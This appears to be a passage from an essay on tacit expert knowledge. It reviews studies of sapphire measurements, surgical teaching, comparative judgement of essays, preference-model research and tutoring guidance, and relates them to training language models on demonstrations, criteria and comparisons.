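Collins found a harder case in the 1990s. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which means that it rings for a long time when struck. A group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but for about 20 years nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group in Glasgow finally passed that figure.

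The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration fades. Friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy and makes the crystal look worse than it is. In 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The group spent three more weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, tried 20 ways of suspending it and got a reading of about 20 million. Checkhov then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

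Some of Checkhov's methods were easy to see. He used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. His threads were very short, and he pumped air out of the chamber for only half as long, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. The Moscow group's book included a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic. The group also wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. They gave no amount, and Collins doubts that anyone could. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left behind. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, which turned out to work only for people with the right kind of skin.

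According to the group's leader, they mainly learned patience. After a morning of identical readings, the Glasgow physicists would have accepted the figure. Checkhov carried on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts. Neither a published Q nor the finished apparatus would show this. The visitors saw the work in progress, but a model trained on a tutor's replies gets only the results, without the tutor's discarded drafts or the moment spent wondering where 99 came from.

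The visits also included correction and plenty of talk. The leader recalled that Checkhov would look at their apparatus and suggest a slight change, and the readings would improve. Other times he would warn that a change would make things worse, and it did. Such correction is close to comparative feedback on the learners' own work. Collins's two studies show that written instructions weren't enough, but not which part of a visit made the difference. Bare verdicts on pairs of set-ups might have helped too, although verdicts on piano-wire set-ups, however many, would not have led anyone to try silk.

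### A stitching lesson with and without a teacher

Surgical educators have used experiments to separate watching from correction. *Teaching suturing and knot-tying skills to medical students* (2007) reports a randomised trial comparing practice with a video to practice with an expert. In an earlier account of the work, *The Utility of Computer-Based Instruction for Teaching Basic Surgical Skills to Novices*, Xeroulis, Park and colleagues report that there were 60 students, none of whom had sutured before.

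All the students first watched an instructional video and took a test on a bench model. The researchers then divided them at random into four groups, each of which practised for about an hour and made 19 attempts. One group practised without help, and another could replay the video whenever they liked. An expert gave the third group feedback during their attempts and the fourth group feedback afterwards. Examiners who didn't know which group a student belonged to rated everyone's technique at the end of the session and again a month later.

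| Help during the hour of practice | Average rating straight afterwards | Average rating a month later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Video to replay | 16.4 | 11.9 |
| Expert feedback during attempts | 17.0 | 9.8 |
| Expert feedback after attempts | 16.1 | 11.2 |

At first, the three groups that had help did about equally well, and all did better than the students who practised alone. A month later all four groups had got worse, and only the video group and the group given feedback after their attempts were still reliably better than the students who practised alone. Students corrected during their attempts may have come to depend on the instructor, though the trial doesn't test that.

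The video group replayed only about four minutes of the video on average during the hour, mostly in the first 15 attempts. The students without help had watched the same video once and practised just as much, yet they ended up nearly four points behind. Practice was therefore more effective when students could go back to the example. This is probably because students who have just tied a bad knot know what to look for when they watch again, and can compare their attempt with the expert's without a teacher. Shaikh and colleagues' method gives a language model a similar comparison.

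The trial does not show that demonstrations and comparisons are equally good. Everyone in it had seen the demonstration, so nobody learned from feedback alone. An expert watching a student can also explain what went wrong, which makes this feedback richer than a bare choice between two attempts. Almost everything that matters in suturing is also visible to an observer. Finally, the trial was too small to show that the three kinds of help are equal, since the 95% confidence intervals for their average ratings straight after practice were between 2 and 5 points wide.

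### What surgeons leave out

Much of a surgeon's judgment is harder to see. In a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, the surgeon has to judge how hard they can push without causing harm. A trainee watching the push can't see how much force would have been too much.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor who was there to observe. All three were regarded in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the researchers took the surgeons through a *cognitive task analysis*, a series of structured interviews designed to draw out the steps and decisions in an expert's work. They compiled a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions from the interviews, then checked how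 many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

| | Steps for which the surgeon said what to do | Steps for which the surgeon explained how | Decisions the surgeon described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to skills becoming automatic with practice, so that experts "have literally lost access" to what they do. That seems too strong, because the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, who evidently could describe much of what they had left out when asked.

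*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later work by Collins, offers a better description, dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Chicago Reference's description of his book on the subject defines relational tacit knowledge as things people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to speak a language acceptably, depends on social and cultural judgments about context, which people acquire by living among others who make them.

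Most of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov would count as relational tacit knowledge. Collins noted in 2001 that the Moscow physicists often didn't realise what their visitors needed to hear, and the visitors didn't know what to ask. The omitted surgical steps are largely relational too. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that Collins finds this kind less interesting theoretically than the collective kind. For someone training a model, it may be the most useful of the three kinds, because a good interviewer can turn it into explicit criteria.

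Interviews don't recover everything. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. On average, they left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a list that three other surgeons helped prepare. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. When interviewed, they described 44% of the whole list unprompted and 66% with prompting. The missing third may include both knowledge that nobody can state and steps that these surgeons don't take.

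Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the artery of the thigh. Surgeons working from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Others had visual aids and surgical instruments to hand, and gave more complete accounts of the steps. (Only one surgeon had the full structured interview, so the study is weak evidence about how much interviews add.)

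These omissions are a good argument for demonstrations over instructions, at least for actions. A surgeon who forgets to mention a step still performs it, and an observant trainee can copy it. Decisions are harder to copy because one operation shows only the option the surgeon took. To learn when to stop pushing, a trainee has to see cases where the surgeon stopped and cases where the surgeon carried on. Similarly, a tutor's demonstrations would have to include pupils making their first mistake and pupils making their fourth. A comparison can show both the chosen and the rejected option for the same pupil, but not what would have changed the tutor's mind.

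### Teaching with the missing steps restored

If surgeons leave out decisions that trainees need, teaching that includes those decisions should work better than the traditional "see one, do one, teach one" method. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021) reviewed twelve studies that tested this in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, and found only one, by Velmahos and colleagues (2004), that reported patient outcomes.

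In that trial, 12 new surgical interns took a three-hour course based on cognitive task analysis, and 14 others learned in the usual way. All later inserted a catheter into a large vein in a critically ill patient. The interns who had taken the course got 12.6 of 14 checklist items right on average, against 7.5 for the others. Two patients had complications, both treated by interns who hadn't taken the course, but that is too few to mean much. The course consisted mostly of practice on models, so the extra practice may explain the result just as well as the extra content.

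Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, came closer to isolating the content. They taught cricothyrotomy to 26 medical students and junior surgeons in two groups. Both groups had a lecture, watched a demonstration on a model and then practised with feedback. For one group, the instructor's slides and script also included the steps and decisions that six surgeons had described in interviews, and the learners had a written aid during practice. That group scored an average of 17.75 out of 19 on the procedure, against 15.14 for the other. So explanation helped even learners who already had an example, practice and correction.

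The size of the gain is less certain. Campbell and colleagues based the final test's checklist on the same interviews as the lessons, which favoured the group that heard the interview material. That group's instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed, although the researchers matched the two instructors for experience and teaching ratings.

The learners also rated their own confidence out of 10. The largest difference was in recognising when *not* to do the procedure, at 9.0 for the group with the interview material and 5.1 for the other. For finding the place to cut, which a demonstration shows clearly, the ratings were 9.0 and 8.9. This fits the idea that words mainly supply the decisions that watching leaves out, although there was also a clear difference for inserting the tube. The ratings are only suggestive, because the group sizes printed with them don't match those in the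 rest of the paper.

When Edwards and colleagues pooled the trials with comparable measures, surgical trainees taught with the interview material scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge and 2.06 higher on technique than those taught conventionally, both very large effects. But the conventional teaching was sometimes a weak comparison. In one trial, the control group read a technical manual while the other group used an interactive website. Edwards and colleagues note that another trial found no difference between a study day and a multimedia tool when both used interview material, so the medium may matter less than one would expect.

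*Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes a trial in which 100 medical students learned a hand operation from either a video lecture or an app that took them through the steps and decisions. The lecture group averaged 75.6% on the test and the app group averaged 89.3%. The test was multiple choice, so it couldn't show which group would operate better.

The two trials that taught only medical students found no improvement in technique. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's account of the decisions. That would fit Ryle's example of the chess player and be encouraging for language models, which start with far more background. But neither trial reported how it drew its teaching material from experts, so the material itself may explain the lack of improvement.

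### Asking and practising

None of these studies tested watching alone. The laser builders had their own lasers to work on, and even the medical students who got no help made 19 attempts at the stitches. The evidence from human apprenticeship supports watching combined with practice. Correction helps when learners can't see their own mistakes, and explanation helps most with decisions that learners can't detect by watching.

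Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of demonstrations provides little practice and no correction or explanation. The model predicts each token of a reply, but the preceding tokens always come from the demonstration, so it never has to recover from a bad start of its own. By contrast, the Glasgow group learned a lot from Checkhov while he adjusted an apparatus they had set up themselves.

Comparisons between a model's own replies come closer to practice, because the expert judges what the model does, but they still lack the conversation between expert and learner. A trainee who hears that the second knot was better than the first can ask why, and the surgeon may then remember a step that never came up in the lesson. A model trained on a fixed set of choices gets no such explanation, so it has to infer the reason from other choices.

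## Standards that judges apply but cannot state

A surgeon who explains why one knot is better than another may not give every reason. Experienced judges often agree on which piece of work is better but give different reasons, or none, so their choices may convey standards that their explanations leave out. The best evidence for this comes from essay markers and from a very large collection of choices by editors, reviewers and readers.

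### Teachers who recognise a good essay

Teachers find it hard to describe the essay they hope for, but have little trouble recognising it in a pile of scripts. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, describes their standard as guild knowledge, which they build by marking and exchanging scripts.

Sadler gives several reasons why a list of criteria can't replace this knowledge. Together, published guides to assessing writing contain at least 50 criteria, from accuracy to flair, though a typical list has seven to ten. A teacher attends to only a few at a time and thinks of the others only when an essay violates one. Small faults also add up. If a marker wouldn't notice a shortfall of less than 5 points on any one criterion, an essay that falls 4 points short on each of ten criteria would pass them all and still be 40 points too weak.

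An expert's own essay violates none of these criteria, so it doesn't show that they matter, just as a good tutor's replies don't show that mockery is bad. A marker choosing between a sound essay and a flawed one may apply such a criterion even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand.

Judges' choices may also be more consistent than their explanations. According to Sadler, a teacher who marks the same essay twice may reach the same verdict but write different comments, and several assessors may agree on a verdict for different reasons.

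### Ranking essays without a marking scheme

Some examiners now assess scripts entirely by *comparative judgement*. They see two scripts at a time and pick the better one without a marking scheme. A statistical model much like Bradley-Terry then turns their choices into a scale. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, credit the method to the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt, who adapted it from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's method of paired comparisons.

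One advantage of comparing scripts is that an examiner's severity doesn't affect the result. Whitehouse and Pollitt explain that a judge decides only which of two scripts is better, so how high or low the judge would have marked them doesn't matter. A harsh examiner who would take 10 marks off both still picks the same one.

In Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 physical geography essays in this way, with a reliability of 0.97. The study also gives evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they judge, which fits the idea of guild knowledge.

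Reliability here means the share of the variation in the essays' estimated scores that isn't error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of estimated scores} - \text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of estimated scores}}$$

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.12, the reliability is 3.88/4, or 0.97. The formula uses an estimate of the error, which can be far too low.

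Whitehouse and Pollitt used an *adaptive* procedure, in which the software uses earlier results to pair essays of similar standing. Bramley and Wheadon simulated this procedure and found that it could produce reliabilities above 0.8 even when every judgment was random. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck then meets other early winners. If it wins half of these later comparisons, the model still places it near the top, because its opponents have high scores too. It rarely meets an essay from the bottom of the ranking, a comparison that might have shown that its early wins were luck.

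*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the team behind the adaptive software later modified its algorithm in response. No More Marking's *Reliability*, a guide from a company that runs such assessments, calls the usual statistic contentious and recommends also correlating the scores from two independent groups of judges. If both groups judged by tossing coins, their rankings would be unrelated, so luck can't inflate this measure in the same way. Kinnear, Jones and Davies say in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that both measures are still widely used.

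High reliability may also have little to do with comparing. Several judges see each essay, whereas ordinary marking often relies on one. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* raises this possibility in its title. The standard formula for averaging $k$ markers, each with reliability $r$, gives

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Ten markers with a reliability of only 0.6 each would reach 6/6.4, or 0.94, between them, with an ordinary marking scheme.

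Agreement among judges also does not show that they are applying the right standard, since they might all favour long essays or neat handwriting. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, object that the method is now used in high-stakes tests despite relatively little research on it. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply by summarising a decade of their own findings on its validity and reliability. The dispute over exact figures matters less for tacit judgment than whether independent groups of judges produce similar rankings without a marking scheme. If they do, their choices, even without explanations, must reflect some shared standard.

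### Learning a standard by judging

It is less clear that a learner can infer the standard from the judges' choices. Sadler's article starts from the puzzle that students often fail to improve even when teachers regularly give them accurate judgments of their work. A student can't learn what to change from a grade alone. Sadler also considers rankings irrelevant to learning, because a student needs to meet a standard, not just beat the rest of the class.

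Sadler recommends giving students both descriptions and examples of good work. Students who see only one example may copy its surface features, so they need several examples of the same standard to see what excellent essays have in common despite their surface differences. A model needs several demonstrations for the same reason, to tell a tutor's norms from the tutor's habits.

But Sadler also wants students to judge other students' essays, which address the same task, contain many kinds of fault and show solutions the reader hadn't thought of. By assessing them alongside a teacher, students pick up criteria the teacher couldn't have explained in advance. A reward model is in a similar position to these students, because it has to predict the expert's verdict on each response.

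Sadler doesn't say whether students would learn more from examples or from judging. The case for each rests on argument and classroom experience, not on an experiment that had some students study examples and others compare essays. Sadler also doubts that anyone can find pairs of essays that differ in only one quality, since changing the vocabulary, for example, usually changes the tone. If that's right, the kind of pairs that let a robot settle one question at a time may not exist for writing.

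### What reviewers, editors and readers chose

Machines can learn from far more judgments than any student can. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts, with 317 million judgments of them, in a dataset called CreativePreferences. Only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals, such as counts of votes or likes. The texts come from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

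The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from choices that people had already made in their work or reading, rather than asking anyone to compare texts. In some tasks, a gatekeeper such as an academic conference had accepted or rejected each text. In others, experts had picked a few winners from a large pool, or a community had voted. Few of these choices came with reasons that the models could use.

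For each task, the researchers trained up to three models to predict the choices:

- The *checks model* sees only what computer programs can measure, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- The *criteria model* also sees scores from a language model that judges each text against articulated criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud.
- The *choice-trained model* is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that learns from the texts themselves and the choices. One version also receives the criteria scores, and the researchers report whichever version does better.

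All three learn from people's choices, including the criteria model, which uses them to weight each criterion. They differ in what information about the text they receive.

To score a model, imagine drawing one text that people chose and one that they didn't. The score is the probability that the model rates the chosen text higher, so guessing scores 50%. For stories on a Reddit forum for creative writing, where the choices are readers' upvotes, the results were:

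| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Points above guessing | Share of the best model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 60.9% | 10.9 | 37% |
| Criteria | 66.5% | 16.5 | 57% |
| Choice-trained | 79.2% | 29.2 | 100% |

Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the *articulability gap*, the part of readers' predictable preferences that a model can learn from the stories and votes but not from the criteria.

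### Missing criteria and misleading cues

The gap would mean little if the search for criteria had missed some good ones. The search used four automated methods and drew on 53,413 criteria that people had already written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the score was levelling off at about 66.8%.

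To estimate what they had still missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If most of the criteria in the latest round of searching are repeats, few useful ones probably remain. Suppose the last round raised the score by $G$ points and a share $\mu$ of its proposals were new. The estimated limit on what further searching could add is then

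$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If $G$ is 0.4 points and $\mu$ is 0.4, for example, the limit is about 0.27 points. This assumes the search finds the most valuable criteria early. For several tasks, including the one on paper citations, the estimated limit was more than 5 points, so those gaps could still narrow.

Better instructions for the language model that applied the criteria added at most 5 points, and only in peer review. More elaborate ways of combining the scores added almost nothing.

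A harder problem is that the choice-trained model might rely on cues unrelated to quality. Readers may upvote a story because it appeared early in a discussion, for instance, and early stories may look different from late ones. The researchers removed or adjusted for dozens of such cues. Adjusting for 70 of them lowered the choice-trained model's score for stories from 79.2% to 73.7%, still well above the criteria model's.

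Other tasks held up less well under this strict adjustment. The choice-trained model still beat the criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider the test too harsh because it also removes real quality that accompanies a cue. For example, a longer story may also be better. They reasonably treat the other ten results as uninformative, but that leaves the size of most gaps uncertain. Even for stories, timing alone predicted upvotes better than the text did, at 82.9%. When the researchers compared only stories posted at a similar point in the discussion, the gap shrank by about 30%.

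The model had learned something that users shared, not simply the tastes of particular people. On a mathematics website where users offer bounties for good answers, it beat the criteria by 2.9 points for users whose decisions were in its training data and by 3.2 points for users whose decisions weren't.

One test was whether the missing information could be put into words. A language model described each story in 60 words, without seeing the votes or the criteria. Another model, trained on these descriptions and the votes, ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.2% for a model trained on the same number of full stories. The descriptions preserved about three quarters of what the criteria missed. Rewriting some of them as flat plot summaries without praise made almost no difference.

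So most of what the criteria missed was in a story's events and tone, which a short description could capture, rather than in some indescribable quality of the prose. But the description couldn't show which events and tones readers would prefer, and the model learned that from their choices.

### How much the criteria captured

Spangher and colleagues could measure the gap on 28 of the tasks. Averages for 19 of them show how much of the choice-trained model's advantage over guessing the criteria captured in each area:

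| Area | Share captured by checks and criteria |
|---|---|
| Press releases | 89% |
| Mathematics | 88% |
| Software | 86% |
| Public comments on US regulations | 86% |
| Humour | 85% |
| Peer review of research | 61% |
| Fiction | 61% |

In most areas, then, stated criteria captured most of the preferences. Results varied somewhat around the averages, and in one software task the criteria missed 28%. Humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest areas to put into words. Programs alone captured only about 30% of the humour preferences, but a language model could apply criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal.

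The gap also varied with the kind of judge. It was typically 4.7 points for community votes and 4.4 for gatekeepers' decisions, but only 2.2 for experts' selections. In fiction, the criteria captured 57% of the preferences in readers' upvotes, whereas the experts' best-of lists showed no gap. One possible reason is that people who award prizes may have to defend their selections, which would favour qualities they can name. But their picks were also harder for every model to predict, which left less room for a gap.

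Gaps tended to be larger when more people contributed to a decision, though most of the variation between tasks had other causes. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. In training on professional judgment, a few expert tutors may resemble a prize committee more than a crowd of readers, so their standards might leave a smaller gap.

Two people also read texts that the choice-trained model had judged well and the criteria model had judged badly. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but had trouble describing these qualities more precisely. Adding criteria based on their observations closed at most 2.5 points of any gap.

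### When the models disagree

The researchers counted how often the criteria-based model and the choice-trained model each picked the text that people chose in cases where the two models disagreed, because a higher average score doesn't show which model does better in those cases.

| What people had chosen | How often the models disagreed | Choice-trained model right : criteria model right |
|---|---|---|
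| Papers with many citations | 27% of pairs | 4.4 : 1 |
| Papers accepted by a conference | 31% of pairs | 2.1 : 1 |
| Upvoted stories | 46% of prompts | 1.5 : 1 |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | 45% of questions | 1.4 : 1 |
| Code that a project adopted | 89% of projects | 1 : 1 |

The choice-trained model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. It did worse in one, predicting the public's favourite cartoon captions, but neither model could see the cartoons.

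The citation result is the most striking but also one of the easiest to doubt, because citations measure attention as well as quality, and a language model may recognise a famous paper from its training data. The choice-trained model rated the well-known "Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks" highly, while the criteria model didn't. Spangher and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in five other tasks and found none, but they couldn't run the test on citations because all of those papers predate the end of the model's original training data.

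They also asked the language model that had applied the criteria to predict directly whether a paper would be highly cited. It ranked 83.5% of pairs correctly without training on any of the citation data, compared with 72.4% for the criteria model. Unless it was recognizing famous papers, the language model had already learned a standard that the list of criteria did not elicit. A few good examples might then be enough to elicit it, but so might a few choices.

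Since developers also train models on written rubrics, the researchers tested what might happen if criteria alone determined the winning responses. They combined stories, jokes and mathematics answers written by people and by several language models, then had the criteria model and the choice-trained model rank each set. The two models agreed on the best text in at most about a quarter of the sets. For one prompt about a necromancer, the text that the criteria model ranked first was a scene between a master and an apprentice, with a lot of dialogue and rising tension. The choice-trained model's top-ranked text was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top text about 10th out of 22.

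Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting text by stated criteria loses unstated preferences, while selecting by unstated preferences loses less of the stated criteria. Their evidence for this asymmetry is weak. On average, the choice-trained model's top-ranked text was at the 71st percentile of the criteria model's ranking, and the criteria model's top-ranked text was at the 69th percentile of the choice-trained model's. (The paper's main text gives the second figure as 0.6, but the appendix gives 0.69.) For mathematics answers, the small difference was reversed. The researchers had no human verdicts on these sets and didn't train a model to satisfy either ranking. The test does show that the choice of scorer often changes which text ranks first.

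### Variety, volume and writing

Spangher and colleagues say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They have ruled out several other explanations, some more firmly than others. They also note that no expert wrote a rubric for the study. Surgeons described many previously unstated decisions when interviewed, and similar interviews with editors or reviewers might produce criteria that automated searches don't find.

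The study shows that choices can convey more than a long list of criteria, at least in fiction and probably in peer review. It doesn't show that choices convey more than demonstrations. The accepted papers and upvoted stories were complete works by people, so a developer could have used them as demonstrations, but the researchers didn't test that.

The choices were also unusually informative because people had written the texts. Thousands of authors produce stories that differ in voice, structure and subject, so readers' votes can show what they think of each. The coverage problem appeared in an early experiment, when the researchers instead had one language model write 16 candidates for each prompt. All the candidates then got the same score on about a third of the criteria, which never happened with texts by people. The rankings of two separately trained preference models had a correlation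 of 0.89 across different prompts but only 0.21 among candidates for the same prompt.

The amount of training data also matters. A model trained on the text and votes of 6,000 stories ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.7% for 24,000 stories and 80.2% for nearly 77,000. On two question-and-answer websites, models trained on an eighth of the data had no detectable advantage over the criteria once the researchers adjusted for misleading cues. One tutor can't supply tens of thousands of judgments, so for a small group of experts, a good list of criteria might capture nearly as much as their choices.

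It is also unclear how well the result applies to experts a developer hires to compare pairs. Spangher and colleagues argue that such comparisons are more artificial than real decisions, and that people who know they are being observed tend to fall back on preferences they can state. An expert choosing between two replies for a dataset may pick the one that's easier to defend.

Finally, being able to predict an expert's choice doesn't mean being able to produce the work. Sadler observes that many people, such as art critics, can appraise things expertly without being able to make them, and that a student may recognise a novel's theme once someone names it but be unable to find it alone. A language model has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it can write many drafts and let a good judge pick the best, but a better judge won't help if none of the drafts is what the expert wants.

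## Expert replies to pupils and customers, passed on to novices

Online tutoring and customer support take place in writing, so companies have records of what their best and worst staff say. Researchers have used these records to help novices reply more like experts, with some success. But because the records included weaker replies too, they offered comparisons as well as demonstrations.

### Two replies to each mistake

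Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, collected 700 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring in American elementary schools. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake and is paired with the novice tutor's original reply and one that an experienced teacher wrote later. In an excerpt that Cho and colleagues reproduce, Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil says he has 10 left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The teacher also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats.

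The researchers also interviewed four teachers to learn the thinking behind the experts' replies, using cognitive task analysis as the surgical educators had. Two of the teachers revised novices' replies to make them "more useful and caring". They met a researcher regularly to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. These discussions led to a framework of three decisions: what kind of error the pupil has made, which strategy to use and what the strategy is for. The framework lists 7 options for the error, such as a guess or a careless slip; 11 for the strategy, such as a hint or a simpler question; and 11 for the purpose, such as diagnosing the mistake.

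The menus allow 847 combinations, and the framework has no rules for choosing among them. Ryle's chess player had the same problem with his maxims. To see how much the choice matters, Wang and colleagues had language models write replies after different people, or nobody, had made the three decisions. Teachers who didn't know who had written each reply compared it with the novice's original, on a scale from −2 to 2 where 0 means equally good:

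| Who made the three decisions | GPT-4's replies | GPT-3.5's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| An expert | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| The model itself | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Chance | 0.26 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 did as well with its own decisions as with an expert's, while the weaker GPT-3.5 did no better with its own than with random ones. A capable model may therefore already know when each strategy is appropriate and need only a prompt to think about it. The experts' own replies averaged 1.02, so they had some quality that even GPT-4 with an expert's decisions didn't reproduce. (Each average comes from only 40 replies, so small differences mean little.)

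### Guidance from conversations and from interviews

Cho and colleagues tested whether a model could describe the experts' thinking better than the experts had. They gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and told it to work out the steps that expert teachers go through before replying. In one version it could use any number of steps, and in another it had to use three, as the framework does. GPT-4o also wrote guidance without seeing any conversations.

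In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second experiment, 85 to 99 people in each condition, none of whom had tutored mathematics, read one kind of guidance and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers measured how far they fell short of an expert's reply to the same pupil.

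| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| The experts' framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guidance from conversations did best in both experiments. It beat the framework by 0.246 points in GPT-4o's replies, and it left novices 0.517 points closer to the experts than the framework did. The guidance also beat the framework when the researchers repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the framework did better with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model.

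Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, but some of the advantage may come from the format. When GPT-4o had to fit its guidance into three steps, its lead over the framework was no longer statistically significant in the first experiment, and there was no lead in the second. The free-form guidance consisted of eight plain instructions, such as asking the pupil to try again. The framework gave novices only the three menus and left them to choose among the 847 combinations. A fairer test of what teachers can put into words would turn their interviews into instructions for novices, as the surgical educators did.

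GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each kind of guidance, but the novices saw only one version of each kind, so its wording may also explain some of the difference. Every novice, including those who received no guidance, saw three example conversations with experts' replies. The second experiment therefore measured what written guidance adds to a few demonstrations, not whether demonstrations work better than guidance.

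### A kinder tone

Most of the improvement was in tone. Compared with the framework, the free-form guidance raised the scores of GPT-4o's replies by 0.448 points for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness, though the difference in usefulness wasn't statistically significant. Among the novices, the advantage in caring was 0.818 points, and the difference in usefulness was again not significant.

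The guidance itself may explain this, since two of its eight instructions are to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. In the framework, encouraging the pupil is only one of the 11 strategies, and motivating them is one of the 11 purposes. About 60% of the replies by novices with the free-form guidance opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of the replies by novices whose guidance GPT-4o had written without conversations.

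It seems unlikely that the teachers knew this but couldn't say it, since the researchers had asked them for caring replies. Expert replies weren't needed to discover it either. Cho and colleagues also tried a college web page's general tips on correcting students, which were unrelated to mathematics. With these tips, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.312 points higher for caring than with the free-form guidance, and about the same overall.

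The free-form guidance scored 0.404 points higher than those tips on usefulness, so the conversations probably conveyed something about teaching mathematics. But it had no clear advantage in usefulness over the framework, which came from what teachers had said. The experiments don't rule out a modest one.

More praise may not help pupils learn, either. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave tutors a tool that suggests replies based on the same three-decision framework. In a randomised trial with 783 tutors and about 1,000 pupils, pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The trial shows that criteria from interviews can improve pupils' results, a stronger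 outcome than a language model's score. It doesn't show that cutting praise helped, and it didn't test guidance drawn from experts' replies.

### Demonstrations and comparisons at once

For each mistake, the researchers gave GPT-4o the novice's reply and the expert's reply, labeled, and instructed it to look at both. Each pair was therefore a comparison as well as a demonstration. The pairs also avoided the coverage problem, because an expert had written one of the two replies. The researchers never gave GPT-4o the experts' replies alone, so the experiment can't show whether the examples or the contrasts mattered more.

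The cookie exchange shows what demonstrations and comparisons could each contribute. Both replies praise the pupil and neither gives the answer, so a preference for the teacher's reply doesn't show whether praising the pupil or holding back the answer matters. It does show that praise alone isn't enough, and that suggesting a picture may be better. A learner given only the teacher's reply would see that it praises the pupil, suggests a picture and holds back the answer, but couldn't tell which of these mattered most.

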